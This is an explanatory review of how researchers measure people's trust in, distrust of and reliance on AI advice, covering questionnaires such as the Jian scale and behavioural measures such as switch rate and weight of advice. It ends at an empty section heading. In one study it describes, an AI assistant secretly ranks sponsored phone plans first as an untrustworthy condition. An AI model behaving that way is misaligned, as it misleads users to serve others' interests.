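# Measuring trust in AI advice and reliance on it, and whether telling people to distrust the AI helps

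## Trust, distrust and reliance: what the words mean and what is at issue

Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study trust in AI advice by looking at the decisions people make after seeing an AI system's recommendation, as when a doctor reads a scan that comes with a suggested diagnosis. Such systems are sometimes wrong, so researchers want to know whether people follow the good advice and catch the bad. They mostly ask people how much they trust the system, or record how often people follow its recommendations. Much of the vocabulary comes from management scholars who wrote about trust between colleagues in the 1990s. Other researchers applied it to automation and then to AI while several of the terms were still disputed.

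### One image, one label, one decision

A task in *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) illustrates the terms. Students and online volunteers saw pictures of faces or everyday objects and had to decide whether each was a photograph or the output of an image generator. Before answering, they also saw a label, "real" or "fake", that they believed came from an AI. The experimenters had written the labels themselves so that they would know which ones were wrong. This kind of stand-in is called a mock-up AI.

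Trustworthiness is a property of the AI, in this case how often its labels are right. *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2025), the dissertation that grew out of this work, reports that 90% of the labels were right at the beginning and end of the session, but only 45% at the worst point in between. Participants did not know these figures. Trust is their attitude towards the AI, which they formed from whatever they noticed and already believed. Reliance is behaviour, in this case letting the label "fake" affect the answer.

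How much people trust an AI can easily differ from how trustworthy it is and from how much they rely on it. Peters and Visser (2023) point out in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that some people will refuse to trust even the most trustworthy model, while others trust a poor one. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, note in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* that people sometimes rely on an AI they report trusting little, or ignore one they report trusting. Self-confidence is one plausible reason. Peters and Visser cite a 1994 finding by Lee and Moray that operators left an automated system unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. A participant who thinks well of the AI but trusts her own judgment more will overrule the AI's label, while one who thinks poorly of the AI but has no idea what he is looking at may follow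 it anyway.

### Trust as a willingness to take a risk

Most later work builds on the definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". The trusting person expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and is willing to depend on their doing it whether or not she can monitor or control them.

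Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from its causes and effects. The causes include three perceived qualities of the other party (ability, benevolence and integrity) and the truster's general readiness to trust others. The effect is that the person takes a risk. In their model, a person takes the risk if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives, and otherwise does not. The same amount of trust can therefore produce different behaviour when the stakes change. A participant might accept the AI's label for a picture without a second look when a mistake has no consequences, but study the picture closely when money depends on the answer, even though her opinion of the AI is the same.

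In the model, trust matters only where there is risk. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he does not trust, because he knows that a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. This looks like trust from the outside, but the employee has not made himself vulnerable to the colleague. Likewise, if participants in an experiment lose nothing by agreeing with a wrong label, their agreement is weak evidence of trust. Participants must also be uncertain about the answer, because when anyone can see that a picture is fake, the label makes no difference, whether or not they trust it.

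Peters and Scharlau tried to create both conditions. They used pilot studies to find a mix of pictures that was neither too easy nor too hard, and they promised a bonus to the three best performers (40 euros in the laboratory version). Peters concedes in the dissertation that such a bonus in no way resembles the risk of a medical decision. It does give participants some stake in the task, and most laboratory studies probably can't do more than that.

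Mayer and colleagues meant their 1995 definition for trust in another party who seems to act with a will of its own. They write that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. It is not obvious that an image classifier is more like a colleague than like the weather, so the definition may not apply to machines. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the usual reference for trust in machines, offers a broader definition. It defines trust, in a passage Peters and Visser quote, as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition keeps the element of risk but does not require the agent to seem to have a will. Lee and See also say that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or the situation too unforeseen, for anyone to understand the machine completely.

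Peters and Scharlau merge the two definitions into one that suits AI advice. They define trust as a person's willingness to rely on an AI, expecting that this will help them reach a goal, when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Peters warns that some findings about trust between people may not hold for machines. This seems a minor problem when the AI is labelling a picture, since the AI's ability is mainly what matters there.

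### Distrust

Researchers disagree about whether distrust is simply a low level of trust. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006) set out the main positions in *Models of interpersonal Trust*. The one-dimensional view, to which they assign the model of Mayer and colleagues, treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, so more of one means less of the other. The two-dimensional view, which Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) proposed in *Trust and distrust*, holds that both can be present at once in the same relationship.

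The argument that trust and distrust are separate dimensions starts from what people expect. In Peters and Visser's summary, trust rests on expecting helpful actions and shows itself in hope, faith and confidence, while distrust rests on expecting harmful actions and shows itself in scepticism, wariness and vigilance. Someone who expects neither help nor harm from a stranger has little trust and little distrust. When both are high, people pursue the opportunities in the relationship while monitoring its risks, as when someone uses an AI system every day but still double-checks certain answers. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) suggests that this mixture may be typical of people who accurately understand what a system can and cannot do.

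Even on the two-dimensional view, high trust usually goes with low distrust, so a negative correlation between them does not settle whether they are one dimension or two. Peters cites factor analyses that favour two dimensions, including one in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025). By contrast, Schoorman, who co-developed the 1995 model, wrote with colleagues in 2007 that they could find no credible evidence for a separate concept of distrust. An intermediate proposal, which Peters admits to having overlooked in earlier papers, keeps the single scale but treats its middle as a distinct state, suspicion.

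The dispute matters for anyone who wants to make people more careful with AI. If trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, increasing distrust means decreasing trust, and people who trust less will presumably follow less advice, whether it is right or wrong. Peters and Visser regard this as the weak point of the one-dimensional view. They argue that being less willing to rely on AI isn't enough to prevent misplaced reliance, because people need to be able to find reasons against relying on it in the particular case. They expect the watchfulness that is part of distrust to give people this ability. If trust and distrust are separate scales, a person could become more watchful and remain just as willing to use the AI.

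That is a hypothesis about what distrust does, and evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes would not confirm it. A wary person may well check more labels, but she may also reject more of them without getting any better at spotting the wrong ones.

### When reliance is appropriate

In the image task, each label is right or wrong, and the participant either follows it or does not. The standard terms describe these four combinations.

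| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Lee and See use the terms "misuse" and "disuse", while Peters and Visser use "overtrust" and "disuse", although "overtrust" here means a behaviour, not a level of trust. The table also simplifies reliance, which Lee and See note is often a matter of degree. For example, someone might estimate a price, see the AI's estimate and move halfway towards it.

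Counting cells also has a less visible problem. Suppose an AI labels 100 images and gets 90 right. A participant who accepts every label without looking at the images ends up with 90 cases of appropriate reliance and ten of over-reliance. One who rejects every label has ten appropriate cases and 90 of under-reliance. Neither has judged the advice, and the difference between their scores comes entirely from the AI's accuracy. Some researchers therefore define appropriate reliance as an ability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, quotes a definition by Schemmer and colleagues under which people must be able to tell correct from incorrect advice "and to act upon that discrimination". The participant who accepts every label has not shown this ability, even though 90 of her cases count as appropriate.

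Calibrated trust is a related idea, but it concerns the attitude. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, follow Muir in calling trust calibrated when it exactly matches what the system can do and how it performs. They add that neither misuse nor disuse then occurs. This can only be true if trust changes from one piece of advice to the next. The participant who accepts every label may correctly believe that the AI is right nine times in ten. Her trust in the system as a whole is then perfectly calibrated, but she still accepts all of its errors.

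Many papers do not state such distinctions. Peters and Scharlau cite a review by Mehrotra and colleagues in which 75% of the articles on appropriate trust defined neither that term nor related terms, and only 14% considered distrust.

### The trouble with perfect reliance

Taken literally, the table implies that people should follow all the right advice and none of the wrong. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau doubt that this goal makes sense, because a person could reach it only by knowing in every case whether the AI was correct, and would then hardly need the AI. Peters writes in the dissertation that such a person would at most use it as a mathematician uses a calculator. There would also be no uncertainty left, and trust plays no role without uncertainty. Peters applies the criticism to his own earlier work, calling the definition of appropriate reliance in a paper he co-wrote oversimplified.

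The argument holds without exception for the image task because there are only two possible answers, so anyone who knows that the label "fake" is wrong also knows that the picture is real. The argument is weaker when there are many possible answers. A doctor may see that a suggested diagnosis cannot be right without knowing a better one. An answer can also be easier to check than to find. For example, a person stuck on a crossword clue may recognise the solution when someone proposes it. In such cases people could sort good advice from bad fairly well and still benefit from it. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau allow that there may be applications where people can always identify the AI's mistakes, but they think the more interesting uses are those where the AI goes beyond what its users know.

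They therefore keep full appropriate reliance as a theoretical aim but set a more modest one for practice, which is that people should catch some errors outright and sense when to be suspicious of the rest. How suspicious people should be depends on the setting, because over-reliance and under-reliance rarely do equal harm. If a radiologist dismisses a correct warning of cancer, the patient may go untreated, whereas accepting a false warning may lead to a further examination that finds nothing.

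Perfection is unattainable, but we still need to know how to recognise an improvement and how to bring one about. The first question is whether people's ratings of their trust, or counts of how often they follow advice, show whether their trust is calibrated to the AI's real quality. The second is whether telling people to distrust the AI and check for themselves improves their decisions. Showing that people became more sceptical is not enough to answer the second question. In a task with two possible answers, an instruction that prevents ten cases of over-reliance but causes fifteen of under-reliance results in five more wrong decisions.

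## Questionnaires: what people are asked and how well the scales work

Researchers usually measure how much people trust an AI by asking them. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers on appropriate reliance, and although all of them measured behaviour, 20 also collected ratings. Researchers need to know what such ratings measure before they can compare them with the AI's real quality. The most popular questionnaire is older than most of the AI systems people now rate with it, and researchers still disagree about how to score it.

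### Twelve statements about a system

That questionnaire began as a checklist of 12 statements in a report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), and was published in a journal in 2000. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust, for example "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, for example "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". To get a single score, researchers usually reverse the answers to the first five, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and then average all 12.

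Jian and colleagues wanted to base their questionnaire on how people understand the word "trust", whereas earlier questionnaires followed each researcher's own theory. With the help of seven graduate students in linguistics or English, they narrowed a long list of words down to 96. Another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or to distrust, and 30 more compared 30 of the words in pairs for similarity. The researchers then used cluster analysis to group words by similarity, and wrote the 12 statements from those groups. For example, "cruel" and "harm" led to the statement that the system's action will have a harmful outcome.

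Jian and colleagues also concluded from the word ratings that trust and distrust are opposites. The more closely a word related to trust, the less it related to distrust, with a correlation of about −.95 across the words. But this finding is about vocabulary, because nobody in the study rated a system they had used. People can agree that "reliable" and "misleading" have opposite meanings and still find a chatbot reliable on spelling and misleading on legal questions. Jian and colleagues wrote that other researchers should validate the scale in experiments with automated systems.

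HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of the scale, credits it with only six of 13 steps in good questionnaire development. The reviewers found no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity, and they could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements or only the words. The lack of a definition shows in the items. Most are about what the system is like, such as whether it is dependable or has integrity, and hardly any are about whether the person would be willing to depend on it. The last item, "I am familiar with the system", doesn't really belong with the others, because people can know a bad system very well. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) found that this item correlated only .33 to .39 with the total score.

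### Newer questionnaires

Several later scales split trust into parts. Körber's 2019 *Trust in Automation* questionnaire has separate scores for how competent the system seems, how understandable it is and how good its developers' intentions are, as well as a score for general trust. *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care* shows the benefit of separate scores. On a five-point scale, participants rated the developers' intentions higher (4.40) than the platform's performance (3.62). HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) reports that the questionnaire has been tested for reliability and validity, though two of its items were added late and were not part of the analysis.

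Hoffman and colleagues' 2023 scale for research on explainable AI has eight statements, seven favourable to the system and one about being wary of it. People who tend to agree with whatever they read will therefore score as trusting. To counter this, the researchers in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reversed three of the favourable statements, so that "predictable" became "unpredictable", and showed all eight in random order. The scale also includes a statement about how fast the system works, which has little to do with trust.

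Choung and colleagues wrote 11 statements based partly on the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model: ability, benevolence and integrity. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested whether people distinguish all three when they rate a chatbot. Benevolence and integrity scores correlated at .97, so the researchers merged the two and kept competence separate. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) also combines benevolence and integrity in one factor, with separate factors for competence, emotional trust and perceived risk. Neither questionnaire has a separate score for distrust.

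Two trust scales may not measure the same thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) reached that conclusion about the Jian scale and a scale that Chancey and colleagues based on Lee and See's framework. Comparing trust scores across studies that used different questionnaires is therefore risky.

### One attitude or two

Scharowski and colleagues carried out the largest test of the Jian scale for AI. They preregistered their hypotheses and showed videos to 1,485 people in the United States. In the chatbot videos, the AI either answered simple questions correctly or made absurd mistakes, such as claiming that the sky is brown. In the self-driving car videos, it either drove safely through a city or approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. Each person watched one chatbot video and one car video,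 one with a trustworthy AI and the other with an untrustworthy one, and rated each AI on all 12 items. The researchers changed the items' wording only by replacing "system" with "AI".

The researchers then used factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between people's answers. If one attitude underlies all 12 answers, people who call the AI reliable should reject "deceptive" about as consistently as they accept "dependable." If the distrust items correlate more strongly with one another than with the reverse-scored trust items, a model with one underlying attitude, or factor, will fit the correlations poorly.

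A model with one factor for trust and another for distrust met two of the researchers' three targets for good fit, while a one-factor model met none. The two-factor model missed the target for RMSEA, a measure of misfit that the researchers wanted below .06. It scored .103, compared with .157 for the one-factor model. Two factors therefore fit the answers clearly better than one, but still not especially well.

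The trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70, much weaker than the −.95 that Jian and colleagues had found for words. The −.70 pools people who saw good AIs with people who saw bad ones, which strengthens the correlation because a bad AI lowers trust and raises distrust. The group means and standard deviations in the paper imply a correlation of only about −.5 among people who watched the same video.

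If trust and distrust are two separate attitudes, averaging all 12 items can give similar scores to very different people. A newcomer who has no opinion of a chatbot might answer 2 to every item. Once the distrust items are reversed, her average is 3.7. An experienced user who relies on the chatbot for poems but distrusts its scientific references might answer 6 to every item, which gives an average of 4.3. Both averages are near the middle of the scale, although the newcomer has hardly any attitude to the chatbot and the experienced user both trusts and distrusts it strongly. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the five distrust items and the seven trust items separately instead of calculating an overall score.

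Averaging can also hide a difference between systems and so change a study's conclusion. *Supporting mental health self-care discovery through a chatbot* used the Jian scale to compare trust in a chatbot and a website. People rated the chatbot lower on the trust items (4.07 against 4.57, p = .03), but neither the distrust items nor the overall score (p = .17) differed significantly. The difference on the trust items is modest and only just significant, so it is weak evidence that people trusted the chatbot less.

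### A second attitude, or a second kind of wording

The second factor could instead reflect how people respond to negative wording, because it contains all the distrust items, and these are also the only items worded negatively about the system. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that mixed wording has produced misleading factors in questionnaires about usability and website design. McGrath and colleagues, who also found two factors, say they cannot rule it out either.

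Careless reading could cause this, and so could acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say. People with this tendency give higher ratings to both "reliable" and "deceptive", and people with the opposite tendency give lower ratings to both. This weakens the negative correlation between the two sets of items, so they start to look like measures of separate attitudes. *Who's a yea-sayer?* (2022) reports that people who habitually trust others are more likely to agree with questionnaire items, so the problem may be worse in research on trust than elsewhere.

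Scharowski and colleagues reply that distinguishing trust from distrust has a basis in theory, which was missing in the case of usability. That is a good reason to look for distrust, but it doesn't show that these five items measure it. They also note that the two scores relate differently to people's emotions. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at .46 with distrust and −.32 with trust. If distrust were just trust reversed, the numbers in each pair should match apart from the sign. However, acquiescence, the tendency to give high ratings to everything, would produce the same pattern, because it pushes all four correlations upwards, making the positive ones stronger and the negative ones weaker.

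Other researchers have repeatedly found two factors, but this does little to rule out a wording effect. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, for example, reports that two factors fitted best in samples of 310 and 508 Chinese adults. These studies use the same items or translations of them, so a wording effect would presumably reappear each time.

One weakness of the wording explanation is that the distrust items aren't simply the trust items with a "not" added. "Deceptive", for example, is not the opposite of "reliable". A chatbot that gets basic facts wrong is unreliable, but few people would suspect it of trying to fool them. The two factors could therefore partly separate doubts about the system's intentions from beliefs about its competence. A small result from McGrath and colleagues' first study fits this idea. The item "I am wary of the system", which doesn't imply bad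 intentions, belonged about equally to both factors. In their second study, though, it fitted better with the other distrust items.

Better evidence would come from a questionnaire that asks about both trust and distrust in terms favorable and unfavorable to the AI. For trust, it would include "reliable" and "unreliable". For distrust, it would include "I see no need to check its answers" and "I feel I should check its answers". If wording creates the second factor, "unreliable" would group with "I feel I should check its answers". If distrust is a separate attitude, the two statements about checking would group together even though they point in opposite directions. An experiment could also look for something that raises distrust without lowering trust. The videos can't be used to test this because the bad AIs changed both scores. A third test, suggested by Scharowski and colleagues, is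 whether distrust scores help predict what people do once their trust scores are known.

The two explanations lead to opposite advice on scoring. If distrust is a separate attitude, averaging the trust and distrust items loses information. If acquiescence causes the second factor, averaging helps, because agreeing with everything raises scores on the trust items and lowers them on the reversed distrust items, so the two effects partly cancel out. McGrath and colleagues average all 12 items and justify this by the scale's high internal consistency (a Cronbach's alpha of .94 or more), but this is weak support because 12 items in two correlated groups can easily reach such a value. Until the question is settled, reporting separate trust and distrust scores is safest, since readers can calculate the overall average from them but can't recover them from the average.

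### Do the questions favour trust?

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, tested whether the Jian scale itself biases people's answers and found that it skews them towards positive ratings. They counted at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered, so any bias could affect a good deal of published research.

The averages from the video study show one way this might happen. The first two columns below come from Scharowski and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from them.

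| Video | Trust items | Distrust items | Distrust items, reversed | All 12 items averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 | 5.69 | 5.04 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 | 3.19 | 2.50 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 | 5.10 | 4.52 |
| Car, not slowing down | 2.06 | 4.95 | 3.05 | 2.47 |

For every video, the reversed distrust items give higher trust scores than the trust items, and including them raises the overall score by 0.4 to 0.5 points. A likely reason is that some of the distrust items are harsh accusations, which people may reject even when they don't think much of the system. Acquiescence can't be the cause, because it would make people agree with the accusations too. Without a true score to compare with, we can't tell whether the overall score is too high or the score from the trust items alone is too low.

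The order of the items might also matter. In the original checklist the five distrust items always come first, so everyone considers whether the system is deceptive before whether it is reliable. This could make people more suspicious, or it could make them answer the milder questions that follow more favourably. Randomising the order spreads such effects over all the items but doesn't remove them.

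The skew doesn't appear in every study. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, an experiment on a weather-hazard aid for pilots, checked for it and found roughly normal scores, with group averages between about 4.0 and 4.6. But scores can be symmetrically distributed and still be half a point too high. A constant shift of that size matters little when researchers compare two groups on the same scale, but more when they treat a score above the midpoint as proof that people trust a system.

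Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaires they use, usually without checking whether the new version still works. Sometimes there is a good reason for the change. In the pilot tests for *Humans vs. Robots*, a study of pointing gestures, some participants thought "the system" meant the stage setup in the video, so the researchers changed the word to "arm". This went against published advice not to modify the scale, but it seems justified because ratings of the stage would have been useless.

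### Short forms and single ratings

The Jian scale has 12 items and takes time to answer, so researchers typically give it only at the end of a task or block. A rating at the end cannot show how trust changed during the task. Someone who lost trust in the AI after an error and then regained it may give the same answers as someone whose trust never changed. Giving the scale more often interrupts the work, and McGrath and colleagues warn that it may also influence how people use the AI.

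They therefore cut the scale to three items, on how far people feel confident in the AI, find it reliable and think they can trust it. To test the short form, they had two new groups, each of about 180 people, read about an AI assistant that had recommended a phone plan. In the untrustworthy versions, the plan had turned out to have poor reception, or the assistant had put sponsored plans first without saying so. The three items distinguished the trustworthy assistant from the untrustworthy one at least as well as the full scale did. When performance varied, for example, the short form averaged 2.66 for the bad assistant and 5.22 for the good one, compared with 3.45 and 5.05 on the full scale. A score of 3 on the short form therefore doesn't mean the same as a 3 on the full scale.

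The short form also predicted whether people said they would follow the assistant's recommendation, but this is weaker evidence for the scale than it seems, because McGrath and colleagues had chosen the items partly for their correlation with such intentions. The participants also had little at stake, since they only read about the assistant, just as those in the video study only watched an AI.

All three items are worded favourably to the AI, so the short form cannot measure distrust separately. If a warning made people more watchful but no less willing to use the AI, their scores might not change. If their scores fell, we couldn't tell whether they had become wary or just less impressed.

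Shortening a questionnaire can make it less sensitive even when the short and long versions agree closely. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a 13-item questionnaire about whether an AI shares the user's values, and a six-item version of it. Total scores on the two versions correlated at .96. The short version still distinguished aligned from misaligned AIs in two comparisons, but in a third, involving a car, the difference shrank slightly and was not significant (p = .076).

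The shortest option is a single question. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory task with an automated aid and marked their trust on a line after each round. This took 40 answers per person, whereas the full Jian scale would have taken 480. The repeated ratings showed that people adjusted their trust partly according to how a round turned out, which could not have been seen from a questionnaire given only at the end. The participants also filled in the Jian scale afterwards, and using both is sensible when there is time.

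A variant asks people how much they trust the system and how confident they are in themselves, then subtracts the second rating from the first. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a study of face matching, used this measure. It comes closer to the choice people face when they disagree with an AI, but a difference of zero can mean that trust and confidence are equally high or equally low.

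With a single rating, researchers also cannot check whether a person responds consistently across items, and each participant must decide whether "trust" refers to the AI's accuracy, its makers' motives or her own willingness to follow it. Kohn et al. (2021) criticise the common use of unvalidated, home-made measures. McGrath and colleagues note that many of these consist of a single item, and they plan to validate a one-item measure of trust themselves.

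A study of healthy distrust might want to add a second question about distrust, but participants may not treat it as a separate question. In Jian and colleagues' word ratings, people treated "trust" and "distrust" as almost perfect opposites. Participants who see both words one after the other in every round will probably assume the questions are the same and reverse their first answer for the second. A strong negative correlation between the two ratings would then be weak evidence that the underlying attitudes are opposites. Asking people how strongly they feel the need to check the AI's answer might work better, because they could feel a strong need to check it and still trust the AI.

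## Behaviour: how reliance on advice is counted

Someone can report a strong need to check an AI's answers without ever checking one, so researchers also measure what people do with its advice. Reliance is hard to count because a person whose decision matches the advice may have followed it or may already have held the same view.

### Answer, advice, answer again

The usual solution is a two-step task. A participant looks at a picture and answers "real" or "fake" on her own, then sees the AI's label and answers again. If she changes her answer from "real" to "fake" after seeing the label "fake", the label probably influenced her. If her first answer was already "fake", nobody can tell how much weight she gave the label. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that researchers cannot infer reliance whenever the first answer and the advice agree.

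The design predates AI advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces it to psychologists' "judge-advisor" studies, in which a judge receives advice from an advisor and decides how to use it. It is now standard in studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use it in some form. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, add an ethical reason for recording the first answer. If a doctor misses a cancer, it matters whether the AI's advice led her to abandon a correct diagnosis or she would have missed it anyway.

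Asking for a first answer also has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real decisions the advice arrives together with the case, so people do not start with an independent judgment. They also warn that people may anchor on their first answer. A participant who has just answered "real" may be reluctant to change her answer, so a two-step study could underestimate how readily people follow advice that they see straight away.

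*Interacting with fallible AI* used a variant that reduces this problem. Participants first judged the pictures without advice, then judged them again one to ten days later with the AI's label already beside each picture. After that gap, few people will remember and defend their answers to 216 pictures. But people do not always give the same answer to a hard picture twice, so some of them would have changed their minds without any advice. Peters and Scharlau did not include a group that answered twice without advice, which would have shown how often this happens.

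### One hundred cases

An invented example shows how the measures differ. A person judges 100 pictures, and an AI labels 80 of them correctly. On her own, she judges 56 of those 80 and 14 of the other 20 correctly. After seeing the AI's labels, she changes some of her answers, but never one that already matches the AI's label.

| The advice is | Her first answer is | Cases | Final answer follows the advice | Final answer is right |
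|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| right | wrong | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| wrong | right | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| wrong | wrong | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **All** | | **100** | **85** | **83** |

She is right 70% of the time alone, the AI is right 80% of the time, and she is right 83% of the time with its advice. Researchers call this complementary performance, meaning that a person with an AI does better than either would alone.

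The simplest measure of reliance is the acceptance rate, which some papers call the agreement fraction:

acceptance rate = final answers that match the advice / all cases

The acceptance rate here is 85%, but she had given 62 of those 85 answers before she saw any advice. If she had ignored the AI completely, the rate would still have been 62%. The more often a person and an AI agree to begin with, the less well the acceptance rate measures the AI's influence.

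The switch rate counts only the cases where the AI could have changed her mind:

switch rate = final answers that follow the advice after initial disagreement / all cases of initial disagreement

She disagreed with the AI in 38 cases (24 + 14) and switched in 23 of them, a rate of 61%. Someone who ignored the AI would score zero. Neither rate takes into account whether the advice was correct. Schoeffer and colleagues describe an AI that is correct in seven cases out of ten and a person who accepts seven of its ten recommendations. With two possible answers per case, the person could get all ten cases right by rejecting the three wrong recommendations, or only four right by rejecting three correct ones.

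Accuracy, which 16 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 papers report, shows whether decisions improved but not how. Accepting every label without looking would have raised the person's accuracy from 70% to 80%.

Many researchers therefore split the results by whether the advice was right, and call the share of wrong advice that people accept "over-reliance". In the example she accepts 11 of the 20 wrong labels, or 55%. But she had already made six of those 11 errors on her own. The advice changed her answer from right to wrong in only five cases, which is 36% of the 14 where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. A formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same five cases by all 38 disagreements and gives 13%. One person's behaviour can produce an over-reliance rate of 55%, 36% or 13%, so comparing papers requires checking the denominator.

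### Errors corrected and right answers kept

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases where the first answer and the advice agree and compute a pair of rates from the rest. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes out their formulas case by case. In words:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

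relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

In the example, relative AI reliance is 18/24, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 9/14, or 64%. Someone who always accepts the advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse. A person who tosses a coin at every disagreement scores about 50% on both. In all three cases the two rates add to 100%, because the person switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. A sum above 100%, such as the 139% in the example, means that the person switched more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

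A study that reported only one of the rates could easily mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature-based ones, and lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant, but the confidence intervals were wide (0.3% to 32.9% for AI reliance and 1.0% to 24.6% for self-reliance). The examples seem to have made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

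*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also shows that an overall score can rise without clear evidence that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. Adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish the two. When an AI is right more often than its users, anything that makes them follow it more will tend to raise the overall score.

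The pair of rates is also incomplete, because it excludes the six cases in which the AI shared the person's error. Such cases can matter in practice, since a doctor may stop looking if the AI confirms a mistaken diagnosis. Cabitza and colleagues, whose approach Raees and Papangelis also describe, keep these cases and name each of the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because they see no objective way to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself.

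The denominators are also small. If the person in the example had kept one more right answer, her relative self-reliance would have risen by seven percentage points. Each participant's first answers also determine which cases count, so different people's rates are based on different cases. A skilled participant makes few errors alone, and those are probably on the hardest pictures, where she has little to help her see that the AI is right.

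A careful person can also have low relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which do not. If all of an AI's errors are random and it is right more often than the person using it, her best policy is to follow it every time, which makes her relative self-reliance zero.

### Moving part of the way

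When the answer is a number, people can move towards the advice without adopting it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone predicts that a pupil will get a grade of 10, sees that the AI predicts 14, and settles on 13. Her weight of advice is 3/4, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she did not move, 1 means that she adopted the AI's number, and a negative weight means that she moved away from it. (Raees and Papangelis's appendix prints the fraction upside down.)

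Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, used a simpler measure in a task of this kind. Participants predicted the grades of Portuguese school pupils from facts such as absences and the parents' jobs, saw an AI's prediction and then revised their own. The measure was the difference between their first and final answers, which depends on how far the advice was from the first answer. A participant who moves from 10 to 13 has shifted by three whether the AI predicted 13 or 20, but she has adopted the advice completely in the first case and moved less than a third of the way towards it in the second. Shafti and colleagues take the shift to represent trust, although it records reliance.

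Dividing by the distance also makes the weight unstable when the first answer is close to the advice. If a person first says 10, the AI says 10.5 and the person's final answer is 12, the weight is 4. If the first answer equals the advice, the weight is undefined. Researchers usually cap the weight at 1 in either direction. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, set the limit at 5 instead. Their participants answered on a slider running from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other, and could end up more confident than the advice was.

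Their results also show why an average weight can be hard to interpret. In experiments with more than 1,100 crowdworkers, some received advice labelled as coming from an AI and others received the same advice labelled as coming from people. Participants used the advice more often when it was labelled as coming from an AI if they were judging paintings, cities and incomes, but more often when it was labelled as coming from people if they were spotting sarcasm. Among those who changed their answers, the distance they moved was similar for both labels. An average weight of 0.5 may therefore mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the participants adopted the advice and the others ignored it. Reporting both the share of people who changed their answers and how far those people moved would distinguish the two cases.

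The weight of advice also does not measure whether the advice was good, and no single weight is always correct. Moving halfway towards the advice is sensible if the person and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, but not if one is much more accurate than the other. Researchers therefore also need to compare people's errors before and after the advice. Shafti and colleagues found that these errors fell significantly when people worked with the better of two AIs, but not when they worked with the worse one.

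### Skill and leaning

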